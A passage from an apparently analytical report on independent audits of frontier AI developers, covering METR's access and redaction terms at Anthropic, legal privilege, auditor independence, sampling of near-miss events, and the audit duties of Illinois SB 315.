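| Second tier | More information | No approval; evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | Perhaps both directions, on records Anthropic selects |
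| Third tier, METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | Both directions, in principle |

METR's separate agreement to investigate the test incidents, which Anthropic announced in September, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, Reuters reported. This matters for the event list because METR can look for events that Anthropic did not identify. Employees may also share confidential information with METR.

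Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits, whereas CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes these areas as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because an auditor who can read a record can classify the event as traced or untraced even if the record can't be published, but would have to guess without reading it.

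Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, could keep much of the evidence from an auditor. If lawyers run the investigation of an incident, the analysis of what went wrong may be privileged. In US law, privilege generally covers the communications but not the underlying facts, so a developer can keep a separate factual record of each event and show that to the auditor. The record would give the event's date, the control that failed and how the event was resolved. If the developer withholds even this, the auditor should count the event as "unable to test", because counting it as traced would reward the developer for withholding the record.

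Redaction limits readers' ability to check an audit more than it limits the auditor's conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing.

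For that assessment, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". This sounds broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions in Reuters' account of the agreement, although METR could say publicly when Anthropic had redacted something. Giving the reviewer both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document also helps, because the reviewer can then see exactly what readers are missing. METR received both versions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

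A tracing audit should lose less to redaction than an assessment of research progress would. The counts of 41, 11 and 7 reveal no trade secrets, so a company would find it hard to justify removing them.

Six people may be too few for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Random sampling partly addresses his concern. At four hours per event, one person could check 59 events in about six weeks, and the interval estimate would show how much uncertainty remained. Compiling a reliable list of events would probably take longer than checking the sample.

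Reuters also reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. A company can choose an undemanding reviewer even if it has no control over what the reviewer publishes. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be particularly useful for tracing events, since employees may not mention an unrecorded near miss in front of their manager.

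### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

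The terms below come from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendment, so the final wording should be the same.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 sets much the same duties as California's law, covering safety frameworks (which developers must follow), transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments for internal use. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail.

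This scope only partly covers updates to risk assessments. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, so an auditor can check whether those reviews took place. The Act does not require the developer to reassess the risk after a near miss between releases. Its wording on what triggers an update is much the same as California's and applies only to the framework itself.

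The framework must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The Act defines these much as California does, so most near misses fall outside the definition. The audit does not have to cover Section 15, which requires the developer to report such incidents to the state within 72 hours.

What an auditor can report as a deviation therefore depends largely on what the developer has promised. If the framework commits the developer to reassessing the relevant risk within 30 days of a near miss, the auditor can sample near misses and report late or missing reassessments as deviations. If it commits the developer only to updating assessments "as appropriate", the auditor will find it hard to call an event with no matching register entry a deviation. The auditor could still mention the event in the assessment of internal controls, but the Act does not require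 auditors to trace events.

The Act entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. A register would also be covered if the developer relies on it to carry out its framework. The developer may still require auditors to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for sensitive material, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check how the first had classified 59 events.

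The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General are also entitled only to a redacted copy. The report must explain the auditor's methods and what information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to learn whether the auditor sampled any events and who supplied the list of events.

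The Act does not define "substantially complied", so an auditor who found seven untraced events in a sample of 59 would have to decide whether that was a material deviation. That question would arise only if the developer had promised in its framework to make a decision on each event.
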